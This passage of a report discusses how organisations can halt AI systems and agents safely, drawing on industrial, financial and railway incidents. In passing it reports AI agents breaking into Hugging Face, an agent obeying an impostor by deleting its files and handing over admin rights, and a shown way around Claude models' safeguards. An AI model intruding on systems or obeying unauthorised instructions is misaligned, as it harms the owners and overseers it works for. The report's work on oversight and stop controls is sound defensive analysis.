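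The standard treats the emergency stop as an addition to other protections, not a replacement for them. A saw blade still needs a guard even if everyone can reach the stop button. Similarly, a bank should not install a barely tested loan system just because a clerk can stop it.

### Why the order matters

Chemical plants show what can go wrong when everything stops at once. Suppose two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat. A pump feeds in one of them, a stirrer mixes them, and cold water flowing around the tank carries the heat away. Cutting power to the whole plant stops the feed, but it also stops the stirrer and the cooling. The chemicals already in the tank keep reacting and get hotter. Many reactions roughly double in speed with each 10 °C rise, so the heat builds up faster and faster, and the pressure may burst the tank.

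To shut down a chemical reactor safely, operators close the feed first and keep the stirrer and cooling water running until the remaining chemicals have reacted. They switch off the pumps only after that. Engineers also fit the valves with springs that close the feed valve and open the cooling valve if the power fails, so the plant moves towards its safe state even if nobody can control it.

Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and notes that trained staff must carry it out in a set order. He cites the American rules on hazardous chemical processes, which require employers to have written emergency shutdown procedures that state when to shut down and which qualified staff are responsible.

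The loan system has a gentler version of the same problem. A good order for its halt would be:

1. Hold all outgoing letters and decisions.
2. Switch off any timer that rejects unanswered applications.
3. Set the flag, so that the inference service refuses new requests.
4. Finish the requests in progress, for up to ten seconds, and put the results in the held queue.
5. Copy the logs and shut down the servers.

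One press of the button should carry out the first four steps, so that the clerk does not have to remember the list. The fifth can follow automatically or wait for an engineer. The bank can also copy the plant's spring-loaded valves by having the mailing program send letters only while it receives a regular signal that all is well. The letters then stop whenever the signal does, even if the first step fails.

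### When a stopped machine becomes dangerous

A machine that has reached a safe state may not stay in it. Late on 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles and left the front locomotive running. Its engine powered the compressor for the air brakes, which were also helping to hold the train.

After the driver had left for the night, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down the engine and put out the fire. With the engine off, the compressor stopped and air slowly leaked from the brakes. Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It ran about seven miles downhill and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes. A month later, the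 US Federal Railroad Administration issued an emergency order on securing unattended trains. Perez cites this order among the precedents for his law of stopping.

The firefighters made a reasonable emergency stop when they shut down the burning engine, but it led to disaster because the train's safe state depended on that engine running. Enough hand brakes would have held the train without power.

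The loan system could fail in the same way if its two stop mechanisms interfere with each other. Suppose the clerk presses the button, and the web application holds the pending decisions by repeatedly sending the mailing program an instruction to wait. An hour later, an engineer shuts down the web application as well, to be thorough. The instructions stop, and the mailing program sends every letter it has been holding. The hold should therefore be a setting in the mailing program itself that stays in place until somebody changes it.

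A safe state may also stay safe for only a limited time. If 10 applications arrive each minute, 4,800 people are waiting after eight hours, and some may lose a house they hoped to buy if the bank takes too long to answer. The longer the halt lasts, the more the bank depends on its fallback to keep the delay from harming applicants.

### Halting an agent

An agent is harder to halt than a loan-screening system because it acts through many other services. For example, a manufacturer's agent might read suppliers' invoices in email, check them against the order database and submit payments through the company's bank.

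Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. The model only produces text, such as a request to pay an invoice. The program, which is ordinary software with access to the bank account, turns the request into a payment. Staff can therefore stop the agent, whatever text the model produces, by cancelling the program's passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that staff may also need controls that quickly restrict the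 agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

Each of these controls leaves something running. If staff cut the connection to the model, the agent cannot plan new steps, but the program may still make payments the model has already requested. If they cut the network, the agent cannot reach the bank, but a payment it has already submitted goes ahead. If they cancel the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access), other services should refuse it, though some take time to do so. Many services issue temporary passes that work until they expire, so an agent with a one-hour pass might keep its access for up to an hour after staff cancel its account.

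According to Turner, the NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that last for the shortest practical time. Credentials that expire after five minutes would cut the longest wait from an hour to five minutes. With separate identities, Heaton explains, staff who notice something odd can tell which agent did it and switch off only that one. If ten agents share one account, staff have to halt all ten.

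How much cutting the network achieves depends on the agent's connections. The NCSC describes four levels of restriction, which Heaton summarises:

- Level 1: the agent can reach the whole internet.
- Level 2: it can reach only an approved list of destinations.
- Level 3: it can reach only the service that runs the AI model.
- Level 4: it has no outside access, and the model runs in the same closed environment.

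At level 3, staff can separate the agent from its model and everything else outside with one network cut. At level 4, there is no outside connection to cut, so staff need to shut down the model or the environment itself. The invoice agent could not work at level 3 or 4 because it has to reach the bank. At level 2, staff can also use its approved list to see where to look for anything it has already sent.

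The NCSC also wants organisations to consider how closely people need to watch an agent. A person may approve each action in advance, watch the agent and intervene when necessary, or leave it to run alone. The ability to stop the agent matters most when a person is watching but not approving each action, because intervention is then the main human check. Turner reports that organisations may want to begin their experiments in office hours, when more people are available, and let agents run at night and on weekends only after the controls have proved effective. Earlier that month the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans.

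*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that the NCSC wrote with other agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays invoices would be hard to fit within that advice. A company that uses one anyway has more reason to invest in a procedure for stopping it safely.

Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window does not reliably halt it. The agent may misread the message, or lose track of an earlier instruction during a long task. The NCSC advises against relying on instructions alone, and Perez concludes that a stop must use controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass.

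An agent that can be stopped by message may also obey someone with no authority to stop it. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The stop was unauthorized, and it was unsafe because it destroyed records and gave a stranger control. A proper stop control checks who is using it and halts the agent without deleting anything.

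Buyers may struggle to learn what controls an agent has. Perez cites a review of thirty deployed agents, which found that most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features. Heaton suggests asking suppliers how to turn the agent off, what it logs, and whether it can have its own identity. A company should ask these questions before it connects the agent to its bank account.

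### Payments and messages already sent

After halting the invoice agent, staff need a list of what it did before they can try to recover the money it has paid. The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts together with records of its access and network traffic, and Turner notes that these should be impossible to alter where practicable. Staff can compare them with the bank's records to see which payments went out.

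The next step depends on how far each payment has gone. If the agent has prepared a payment but not submitted it, staff can delete it. If the agent has submitted a payment for a later date, EU law generally lets the company cancel it until the end of the business day before that date. Otherwise, a company usually cannot revoke a payment once its bank has received the order. An instant transfer in euros reaches the other account within about ten seconds, so by the time anyone reacts, the company can only ask for the money back.

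The hardest payments to sort out are those the halt interrupted. If staff cut the network while the agent was submitting a payment, the company may not know whether the bank received it, and sending it again could pay the recipient twice. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique reference before sending it, so that staff can use the reference to ask the bank whether the payment arrived.

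Emails raise a similar difficulty, since once a supplier has read a message, the company can only send a correction. If the agent has passed part of its work to another agent, staff have to find and halt that one separately.

Perez observes that many deployed agents lack a way to reverse their actions. For payments, a short delay is often a good substitute. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments an hour, and a separate program that the agent cannot change holds each one for fifteen minutes before sending it to the bank. At any moment, 20 × 0.25 = 5 payments are waiting, and a stop prevents all five from being sent. In normal operation, suppliers get their money fifteen minutes later, which hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days. The same delay would be useless for an agent trading shares, because the price could change before the order went through.

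## The case for letting operating staff stop the system

In the loan-screening example, the stop button takes effect within a minute, but the clerk needs half an hour to find a manager who will let her press it. The case for giving her stop authority is that this half hour does more harm than her occasional mistakes would. It has three premises:

- Operating staff often see harm before anyone else does.
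- The harm grows while they wait for approval.
- A halt is usually easier to undo than the harm it prevents.

If all of these are true, asking a manager first makes a real fault worse, while stopping the system immediately does little harm if there turns out to be no fault. The argument also assumes that managers would not prevent enough wrong stops to justify the wait.

### Where the premises fail

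The clerk sees harm early because she reads the files of rejected applicants, but she is badly placed to see harm that shows up only in totals. Suppose the system normally rejects 30% of applicants, and a software update raises that to 36% for one ethnic group. If she sees 20 applicants from that group in a day, the update would raise the average number of rejections from 6 to about 7. Chance alone commonly moves the count by 2 in either direction, so she could not detect the change. An analyst with 5,000 of the group's files would find about 1,800 rejections instead of 1,500, a difference far too large to be chance. For this kind of fault, the analyst needs stop authority more than the clerk does.

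Waiting for approval does not always increase the harm. If an agent has already emailed the bank's customer list to a stranger, halting it may prevent a further leak but cannot undo the first. Or suppose the bank prints its rejection letters during the day and posts them at five. A clerk who notices the fault at ten in the morning can spend half an hour looking for a manager without harming any applicant, provided somebody removes the wrong letters before the post goes. Approval also takes little time if the manager sits at the next desk.

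The claim that a halt is easier to undo is weakest when the system prevents harm. If a bank halts the software that blocks suspicious card payments, thieves can spend money that the bank may never recover. Even for loans, the difference is one of degree, because the bank can reopen a wrongly rejected file, while an applicant who waits too long during a halt can lose a house. The claim is much stronger when letting the system run would cause a death or an irrevocable payment.

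Staff may also lack the technical means to stop a system, even if they have the authority. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and to identify what was missing when a stop would have been possible but nobody made one. When the harm was informational, economic or societal, the usual obstacle was a legal or institutional gap, such as a lack of authority to stop the system. When the harm was physical or the system was an agent, there was usually no technical means of halting it. Classification by language models is a rough guide, but the pattern is plausible. Permission may be all a bank clerk needs to stop a system, but a clerk watching an agent may have no control that halts it.

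### The "Level 2" rule

*Who Can Trigger Break-Glass (Level 2 or Above)*, an undated page of compliance guidance, sets a rule that anyone at Level 2 or above in an organisation's "oversight pyramid" should be able to stop a high-risk AI system without approval from senior management. Its reasons are that the person closest to the system is most likely to see harmful behaviour first and that waiting for approval may increase the harm. The page does not discuss whether a halt is easy to undo, so it offers no guidance on systems that are dangerous to stop.

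The pyramid has six levels:

| Level | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers who monitor the system's technical condition |
| 2 | Staff who work with its outputs every day, such as recruiters using a screening tool or analysts reviewing credit recommendations |
| 3 | Product managers and heads of business units |
| 4 | Compliance, legal and data protection staff |
| 5 | Executives and board members |
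| 6 | Outside bodies, such as regulators and external auditors |

The loan clerk is at Level 2, so the rule gives her stop authority. But "Level 2 or above", read literally, excludes the engineers at Level 1. Under the same scheme, they can return the system to an earlier version without asking, but that may not help if the earlier version has the same fault. The literal reading also lets an external auditor halt the bank's lending, which is presumably not intended. A bank that adopts the rule should list the roles it means. The page recommends keeping a documented list of authorised people and explaining it to staff during training.

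This rule is advice, not law. The EU AI Act contains no pyramid and no Level 2. A bank that gave stop authority only to its shift supervisors would depart from the guidance, but would not breach the Act for that reason alone.

The page also gives no evidence that approval delays cause harm in practice. Accident investigations are better evidence because they record who wanted to stop, who could have, and when.

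### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Claymore and Tartan, which both kept producing while it burned. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), the explosion broke oil pipes on Piper Alpha, and the still-pressurised pipelines between the platforms fed the leaks.

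SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind major accidents, reconstructs what happened on the Claymore platform from the 1990 report of the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen. Occidental ran both Claymore and Piper Alpha, and its emergency manual gave Claymore's manager, S. B. Sandlin, authority to shut down production on his own initiative. His operations superintendent, Davidson, urged him to do so.

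| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 22:00 | Piper Alpha explodes, and Sandlin learns of its distress call |
| About 22:15 | Davidson hears of the fire by radio from a nearby firefighting vessel and says he wants to close the main oil line. Sandlin keeps producing |
| 22:20 | The gas pipe from Tartan bursts on Piper Alpha. Davidson raises a shutdown again |
| 22:30 | Davidson hears that people are in the water and raises it once more. Sandlin keeps producing |
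| About 22:50 | Another gas pipe bursts. Davidson shouts to Sandlin, who is speaking to managers onshore, to ask them whether Claymore should shut down |
| About 23:00 | Claymore begins a controlled shutdown |
| About 23:10 | Claymore's oil production has stopped |

Sandlin had reasons to continue. The pressure in Claymore's pipelines was steady, so he thought they were not leaking. He believed Piper Alpha's crew could control the fire with the platform's pumps. Under Occidental's manual, the platform in trouble was supposed to start a shutdown of the whole system by telling the others. Sandlin told the inquiry he would have stopped if Piper Alpha had asked, but the explosion had wrecked its control room, so no request came. In a serious incident in 1984, Piper Alpha's manager had not asked Claymore to stop, and SINTEF reports that this also influenced Sandlin.

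Sandlin said that he finally decided to shut down Claymore himself when Davidson shouted that conditions on Piper Alpha were much worse. But MacAllan, Occidental's production and pipeline manager onshore, said that he ordered the shutdown after learning that Claymore was still producing. Cullen concluded that the shutdown resulted directly from MacAllan's instructions and that Sandlin had not wanted to take responsibility for it.

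The delay was therefore mainly a failure to decide. Claymore had a working control, and its manager did not need anyone's approval to use it. He misjudged the fire and had never trained for an emergency on another platform. Cullen thought regular exercises would have prevented much of the confusion and hesitation on both Claymore and Tartan.

Hierarchy made the delay worse. Davidson had wanted to stop since about 22:15, but he spent some forty minutes asking his superior, Sandlin, who kept saying no. This was an approval delay in which the manager was available but made the wrong decision. Sandlin told the inquiry that his subordinates could have shut down production themselves. If that is right, Davidson may have had the authority to stop but not used it, perhaps because nobody had made it clear to him.

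It is much harder to say how many lives a faster stop would have saved. Cullen thought the Tartan gas pipe would probably have burst later if the neighbouring platforms had stopped producing oil before 22:20. When the pipe burst, it initially released about 3 tonnes of gas per second, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Cullen was less certain that stopping the oil after the burst would have made much difference, since the fire then had gas to burn.

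Davidson first asked for a shutdown about five minutes before the pipe burst. Claymore's controlled shutdown, chosen to avoid trouble with its compressors, took ten minutes. An emergency shutdown would have taken effect at once, but Tartan would have had to stop as well. If Davidson had been allowed to act alone, the shutdown would have begun about 45 minutes sooner, but it might still have come too late to slow the fire much.

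The case supports front-line stop authority in that the subordinate was right well before the manager. It also shows that someone with written authority to stop may not use it if the procedures lead them to wait for a signal. Cullen recommended that regulations require a procedure for shutting down an installation during an emergency on a connected one, if continued production could make the emergency worse. Such a procedure would have given Sandlin a reason to stop that did not depend on a call from Piper Alpha.

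### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's automated trading failure in 2012 is closer to an AI incident, because software caused the harm very quickly. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. In late July 2012 it installed new SMARS code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The flag now started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer counted the shares already bought or sold for a customer's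 order, so it kept sending smaller orders after the customer's order was filled.

Knight had a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

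Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, but several systems fed that account, and nobody could quickly tell which one was responsible. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm when the account exceeded it, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to repair SMARS while the system continued to trade. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

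Knight's loss came from poor diagnosis and missing controls. The SEC's findings don't mention anyone having to wait for permission to stop, so the case is not evidence that approval delay caused the loss. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no automatic link between the firm's financial limits and the flow of orders. The SEC said that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had nothing similar.

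The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them.

Authority alone might not have helped Knight's technicians, because they were trying to find the fault before stopping the system. Staff can stop a system without knowing what caused the problem. Perez notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff and automated tools detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Knight's staff could have followed a rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards if positions grew and nobody could explain them within a minute.

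Even that rule would have been too slow for this system. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million. If all $6.65 billion passed through the account at a steady rate, the account exceeded its limit in about one second, before anyone could have pressed a button. A system that does harm this quickly needs an automatic stop as well as people who can halt it.

### Alarms, refusals and stops

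A company that tells its staff that they may "stop work" may be giving them much less than stop authority. California's process safety rule for oil refineries, which the state adopted in 2017 after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, separates three powers that the phrase often runs together:

- Every employee, including contractors' employees, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
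- Every employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it shut down a process, partly or completely, because of a safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

"Operator" here means the worker who runs that part of the refinery, not the company. The rule leaves the decision to someone close to the equipment, but not to everybody, which suits a plant where closing the wrong valve first can cause an explosion. A cleaner who smells gas may not know how to shut the unit down safely, but under this rule can warn an operator, who can act without calling a manager.

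American law protects refusals more widely. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio, refused to climb onto a wire-mesh screen high above the factory floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen and died less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent the two men home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects workers who refuse a dangerous task. The worker must reasonably and in good faith fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and have too little time to get the danger removed through the usual channels. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct it. The Court noted that the regulation lets workers keep themselves out of danger but gives them no power to order the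 employer to fix the hazard or to clear other people from the area.

That protection does little for the people whom an AI system harms. A sawmill stops if the sawyers walk out, but the loan-screening system issues decisions whether or not the clerk is watching it. If she refuses to work with it, it still wrongly rejects 2 applicants a minute, and the person most likely to notice the errors is no longer watching. If a clerk had to sign every decision and ten clerks shared the work equally, her refusal would hold up a tenth of the decisions until somebody else took over her share.

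A worker who finds a problem on a Toyota assembly line pulls a cord or, in newer plants, presses a button. This lights up a signal board, called an andon, to show where help is needed, but does not stop the line immediately. A team leader has until the car reaches the end of that work station, usually less than a minute, to deal with the problem. If the leader solves it in time, a second pull cancels the signal and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops when the car reaches a fixed point, where the workers at other stations have also finished their tasks. Small stocks of cars between sections of the line let the rest of the factory continue for a while.

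An andon pull stops the line if nobody answers, whereas a clerk's unanswered request for approval leaves the system running. The bank could copy the andon rule by giving a supervisor two minutes to cancel a clerk's stop. If the supervisor did not respond, the system would halt, having wrongly rejected 4 people during those two minutes instead of 60 during the half-hour wait for approval. The time from fault to halt would fall from 46 minutes to 18.

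This arrangement helps when managers are absent or slow to reply. It would not have helped on Claymore, where Sandlin was present and would presumably have cancelled Davidson's signal. To protect against a mistaken supervisor, an organisation has to keep the worker's stop in force until somebody has checked the facts, or let another person overrule the cancellation.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at trading venues. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so they can cancel one group of orders and leave the others.

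The regulation is more specific than the EU AI Act about who must be able to reach the control. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must at all times have access to the kill functionality or direct contact with someone who does. A firm may therefore limit access to a few people, as long as compliance staff can always contact one of them directly. The regulation does not state that people with access may use it without a superior's agreement, so a firm could meet the access requirement and still have an approval delay.

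Knight needed to stop the program as well as cancel its orders, because the orders were turning into trades and SMARS kept sending new ones. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down a trading algorithm or system without creating disorderly trading conditions. It also requires alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, whereas Knight's 97 emails went largely unread for an hour and a half.

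| Rule | Who may raise an alarm | Who may refuse their own work | Who may stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California refinery rule | Any employee, by recommending a shutdown | Any employee facing a task that could kill or seriously injure | The qualified operator in charge of the unit |
| *Whirlpool v. Marshall* | The worker should ask the employer to correct the danger where possible | A worker who meets the conditions | Nobody gains this power |
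| Toyota's andon | Any worker on the line | Not covered | Any worker, unless the team leader cancels in time |
| EU trading regulation | Staff who monitor trading, with automatic alerts | Not covered | Whoever the firm gives access, with compliance staff in direct contact or able to act themselves |
| "Level 2" advice | Not the subject of the rule | Not covered | Anyone at Level 2 or above |

The California and Toyota arrangements fit together quite well for the loan-screening system. Any employee who notices a pattern, including the analyst who studies totals, could report it to the clerk in charge of the review desk, who could halt the system without a manager's agreement. If the clerk did not answer within two minutes, the system would halt automatically. The bank should write down which of these powers each person has, because a clerk who reads only that she may "stop work" could reasonably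 conclude that she may stop her own work but not halt the system.

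## The case for requiring approval, and the safeguards that answer it

Asking a manager before halting an AI system costs time, but it can prevent a halt that would do more harm than the fault. The clerk in the loan-screening example does not hear from the applicants who would wait during a halt, and she may not know what else in the bank depends on the system. The case for approval rests on four dangers:

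- A halt can cut off a service that people depend on.
- Operating staff may not see its effects elsewhere.
- Some systems, such as a chemical plant's controls, are dangerous to stop abruptly.
- A control within many people's reach invites mistakes, pranks, sabotage and impersonation.

Suppose the bank's card-fraud software runs on the same servers as the loan system. If the clerk shuts them down, thieves can use stolen cards until somebody restarts the servers, and nothing on her screen warns her of this. A manager who knows about the shared servers would tell her to halt only the loan decisions.

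Approval helps here because the manager knows something the clerk does not. If the manager doesn't know about the shared servers either, asking him adds a half-hour delay without adding protection. On the Claymore platform, the manager understood the fire less well than the subordinate who was urging him to stop.

### What people lose when a service stops

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt organisations' daily work and advises them to plan for one. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out that when AI is built into business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut it down. A vendor that halts a model for every customer at once can't know what each of them uses it for.

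Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was this broad. The company had supplied Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure, so the halt took a tool for finding software weaknesses away from people who protect essential services. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, Perez reports. The US government had acted because someone had shown a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. If Anthropic was right, this was a wrong stop, but the government disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders judge.

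On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In both cases people suddenly lost a service, but neither Perez nor the Observatory measures how much that harmed them.

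Perez gives figures for a halt outside AI, the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the US Department of the Interior imposed after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010. A federal judge blocked the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, and reports that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill damaged the same economy, so it is hard to tell how much of this loss the ban caused. But rigs left the Gulf, and they do not return immediately when a ban is lifted.

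### False alarms on the railway

Railways have let passengers raise an emergency alarm for more than a century, so they have long experience of misuse. The Gazette (2019) reports that in 2018, passengers on Greater Anglia, which runs trains in the east of England, set off the alarm 219 times without good reason and caused about 4,100 minutes of delay. That is about 19 minutes each time. *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* (Holden, 2019) reports that the company described all 219 as malicious. However, its head of safety told the Gazette that some people had recently pulled the alarm because they had fallen asleep and missed their stop, which is selfish rather than malicious.

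Wrong alarms caused only a small part of the company's delays. For the year to March 2019, the Office of Rail and Road's *TOC Key Statistics (April 2021 to March 2022)* (2022) attributes 495,870 minutes of delay on Greater Anglia to Network Rail, which owns the track, and 209,576 to the company itself. The alarms amount to 0.6% of that total, though the comparison is rough because the alarm figures overlap with that year by only nine months. These minutes measure delay to trains rather than to individual passengers. If a train carries 300 passengers, a 19-minute stop delays them by a combined 95 hours.

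Later figures show that some wrong stops come from people who need help. Between 1 April and 4 September 2021, Greater Anglia recorded 89 alarms, 1,032 minutes of delay and nine cancelled trains. Most alarms were malicious, but 13% came from customers who wanted assistance, according to RailStaff. A separate help button might have prevented those. A bank could likewise give clerks an easy way to ask an engineer a question, so that they don't halt the loan system to get an answer.

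### Why an alarm between stations may not stop the train

An 1868 law required British railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, but not a brake. Perez reports that by 1933, railway rules described a handle that stopped the train and set a £5 penalty for improper use. On current carriages, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can keep the train moving to a safer place. Practice still varies, and RailStaff reports that Greater Anglia drivers stop whenever the alarm sounds.

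The reason for carrying on is that a train between stations is a bad place to handle an emergency. Passengers may have to climb down beside electrified rails, and help takes longer to arrive. *Detrainment onto live track near Peckham Rye* (2018), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes one such case. In November 2017, a faulty component applied the brakes on a London Overground train with about 450 people aboard, just short of a station. The driver could not release them, and he and a member of the station staff began leading passengers onto track that was still live.

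On the London Underground's Central Line, a passenger who pulls the emergency handle applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with the emergency better. The passenger needs nobody's approval either way, but the train stops where it is less dangerous to do so.

### Holland Park

RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) describes how the Central Line's arrangement failed on 25 August 2013. A motor under the sixth carriage had short-circuited, and smoke and a burning smell entered the train. A passenger pulled the alarm as the train was leaving Holland Park station. The train stopped after about five metres, with its front carriage partly in the tunnel.

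The driver answered through an intercom and asked what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. Passengers set off seven alarms over almost three minutes. His training had covered only alarms from a single carriage, so he took each new alarm for the first one sounding again. He believed he had spoken to the whole train, but the intercom connected him to only one carriage at a time, and most passengers heard nothing.

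The doors stayed locked because part of the train was in a tunnel, and the rules required the driver to investigate before opening them. The controllers could see on the platform cameras that people were climbing out, but they could not tell the driver because he had left his cab without his radio. The first passenger left about 100 seconds after the train stopped. Around 13 people, including children, climbed over the barriers between carriages. The camera footage that RAIB describes shows them reaching the platform, although Perez writes that they climbed onto the track. A member of staff opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest a minute later.

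Nobody reported an injury. RAIB found that the passengers were at virtually no risk from fire, although those climbing out could have fallen onto the track. Fear had spread because passengers saw no staff, could not open the doors and perceived "little or no response" to their alarms. The halt also affected people elsewhere. About 800 left the station by a spiral staircase, the westbound service stopped for 19 minutes, and another train stood in the tunnel behind. Central Line trains normally drive themselves, so this is a documented case in which halting an automated service harmed its users through fear and delay.

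This case gives some support to requiring approval, because the passengers could not know that the train would be safer once it reached the next station. But the controllers, who knew more, also missed a chance to stop the train in a better place. Staff at the previous station had reported the burning smell, and the controllers then had 73 seconds to hold the train at Holland Park. With the whole train at the platform, the driver could have opened the doors at once.

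The passengers also needed to know that somebody had received their alarm. A clerk who presses a stop button and sees no change may press it again, or shut down the servers, which would also stop the fraud checks. The loan system should therefore confirm the halt on her screen within seconds and tell applicants that their applications are on hold. This safeguard takes little work, but the bank has to write the messages in advance and send them from software that still works during the halt.

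It also has to keep training people for a situation they may never meet. At Clapham Common in May 2023, an alarm again stopped a smoky Underground train with some carriages in the tunnel. The doors stayed closed, and nearly 100 passengers got themselves out, according to RAIL's *RAIB releases report into uncontrolled evacuation at Clapham Common* (2024). RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) notes that staff training had used Holland Park as an example for several years, then dropped it. RAIB had also recommended a review of the alarm's design after Holland Park. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* records that London Underground carried out the review and proposed no further action.

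### Keeping impostors and pranksters out

An identity check can limit who stops the system without the delay of finding a manager. The clerk has already signed in to review applications, so the button only has to check that her name is on the list of people with stop authority. Even if she had to enter a code that took 20 seconds, the system would make fewer than one wrong rejection on average in that time. If the check fails, for instance because she has forgotten the code, wrong rejections can accumulate, so the bank needs another way to stop the system, such as a second authorised person on every shift.

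Requiring approval does not remove the need to check identities. Someone who can trick an agent into shutting down by copying its owner's display name could also copy a manager's name to approve a false stop or cancel a real one. Staff who receive such an instruction by phone should ring the manager back on a number they already have. If that takes three minutes, a faulty loan system wrongly rejects 6 more people, so the clerk should halt the system before checking an instruction to cancel the stop.

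A saboteur may attack the stop mechanism itself. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Requiring a manager's approval does not protect against this, since the attacker bypasses the staff. Hosting the stop control on a separate computer makes such an attack harder, but that computer must also be maintained and protected.

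Logging addresses another weakness of open controls, which is that nobody can tell who used them. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), Maryland's highest court would not presume that a store was to blame when its escalator stopped suddenly, since anybody nearby could have pressed the stop button. Logging each use of an AI system's stop button removes that doubt with almost no added burden, but it deters malicious stops only if people expect somebody to read the log.

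Penalties have not ended misuse on the railway. Greater Anglia's passengers set off those 219 alarms despite a possible fine of £1,000, although nobody knows how many more there would have been without it. The threat should work better in a bank, where the log identifies every clerk, than among anonymous train passengers.

But penalties can also frighten people who act in good faith. Hello Rayo's *Incorrect use of alarms caused 30 hours of delays in six months* lists, among the South Western Railway passengers who used the alarm wrongly, one who was worried about an unattended bag and delayed a train by 17 minutes. If the company fined that passenger, others might ignore the next bag. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which allows for honest mistakes. A bank should go further and punish only stops made in bad faith. Some careless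 clerks will then escape punishment, but training can deal with carelessness.

### Requiring a second person

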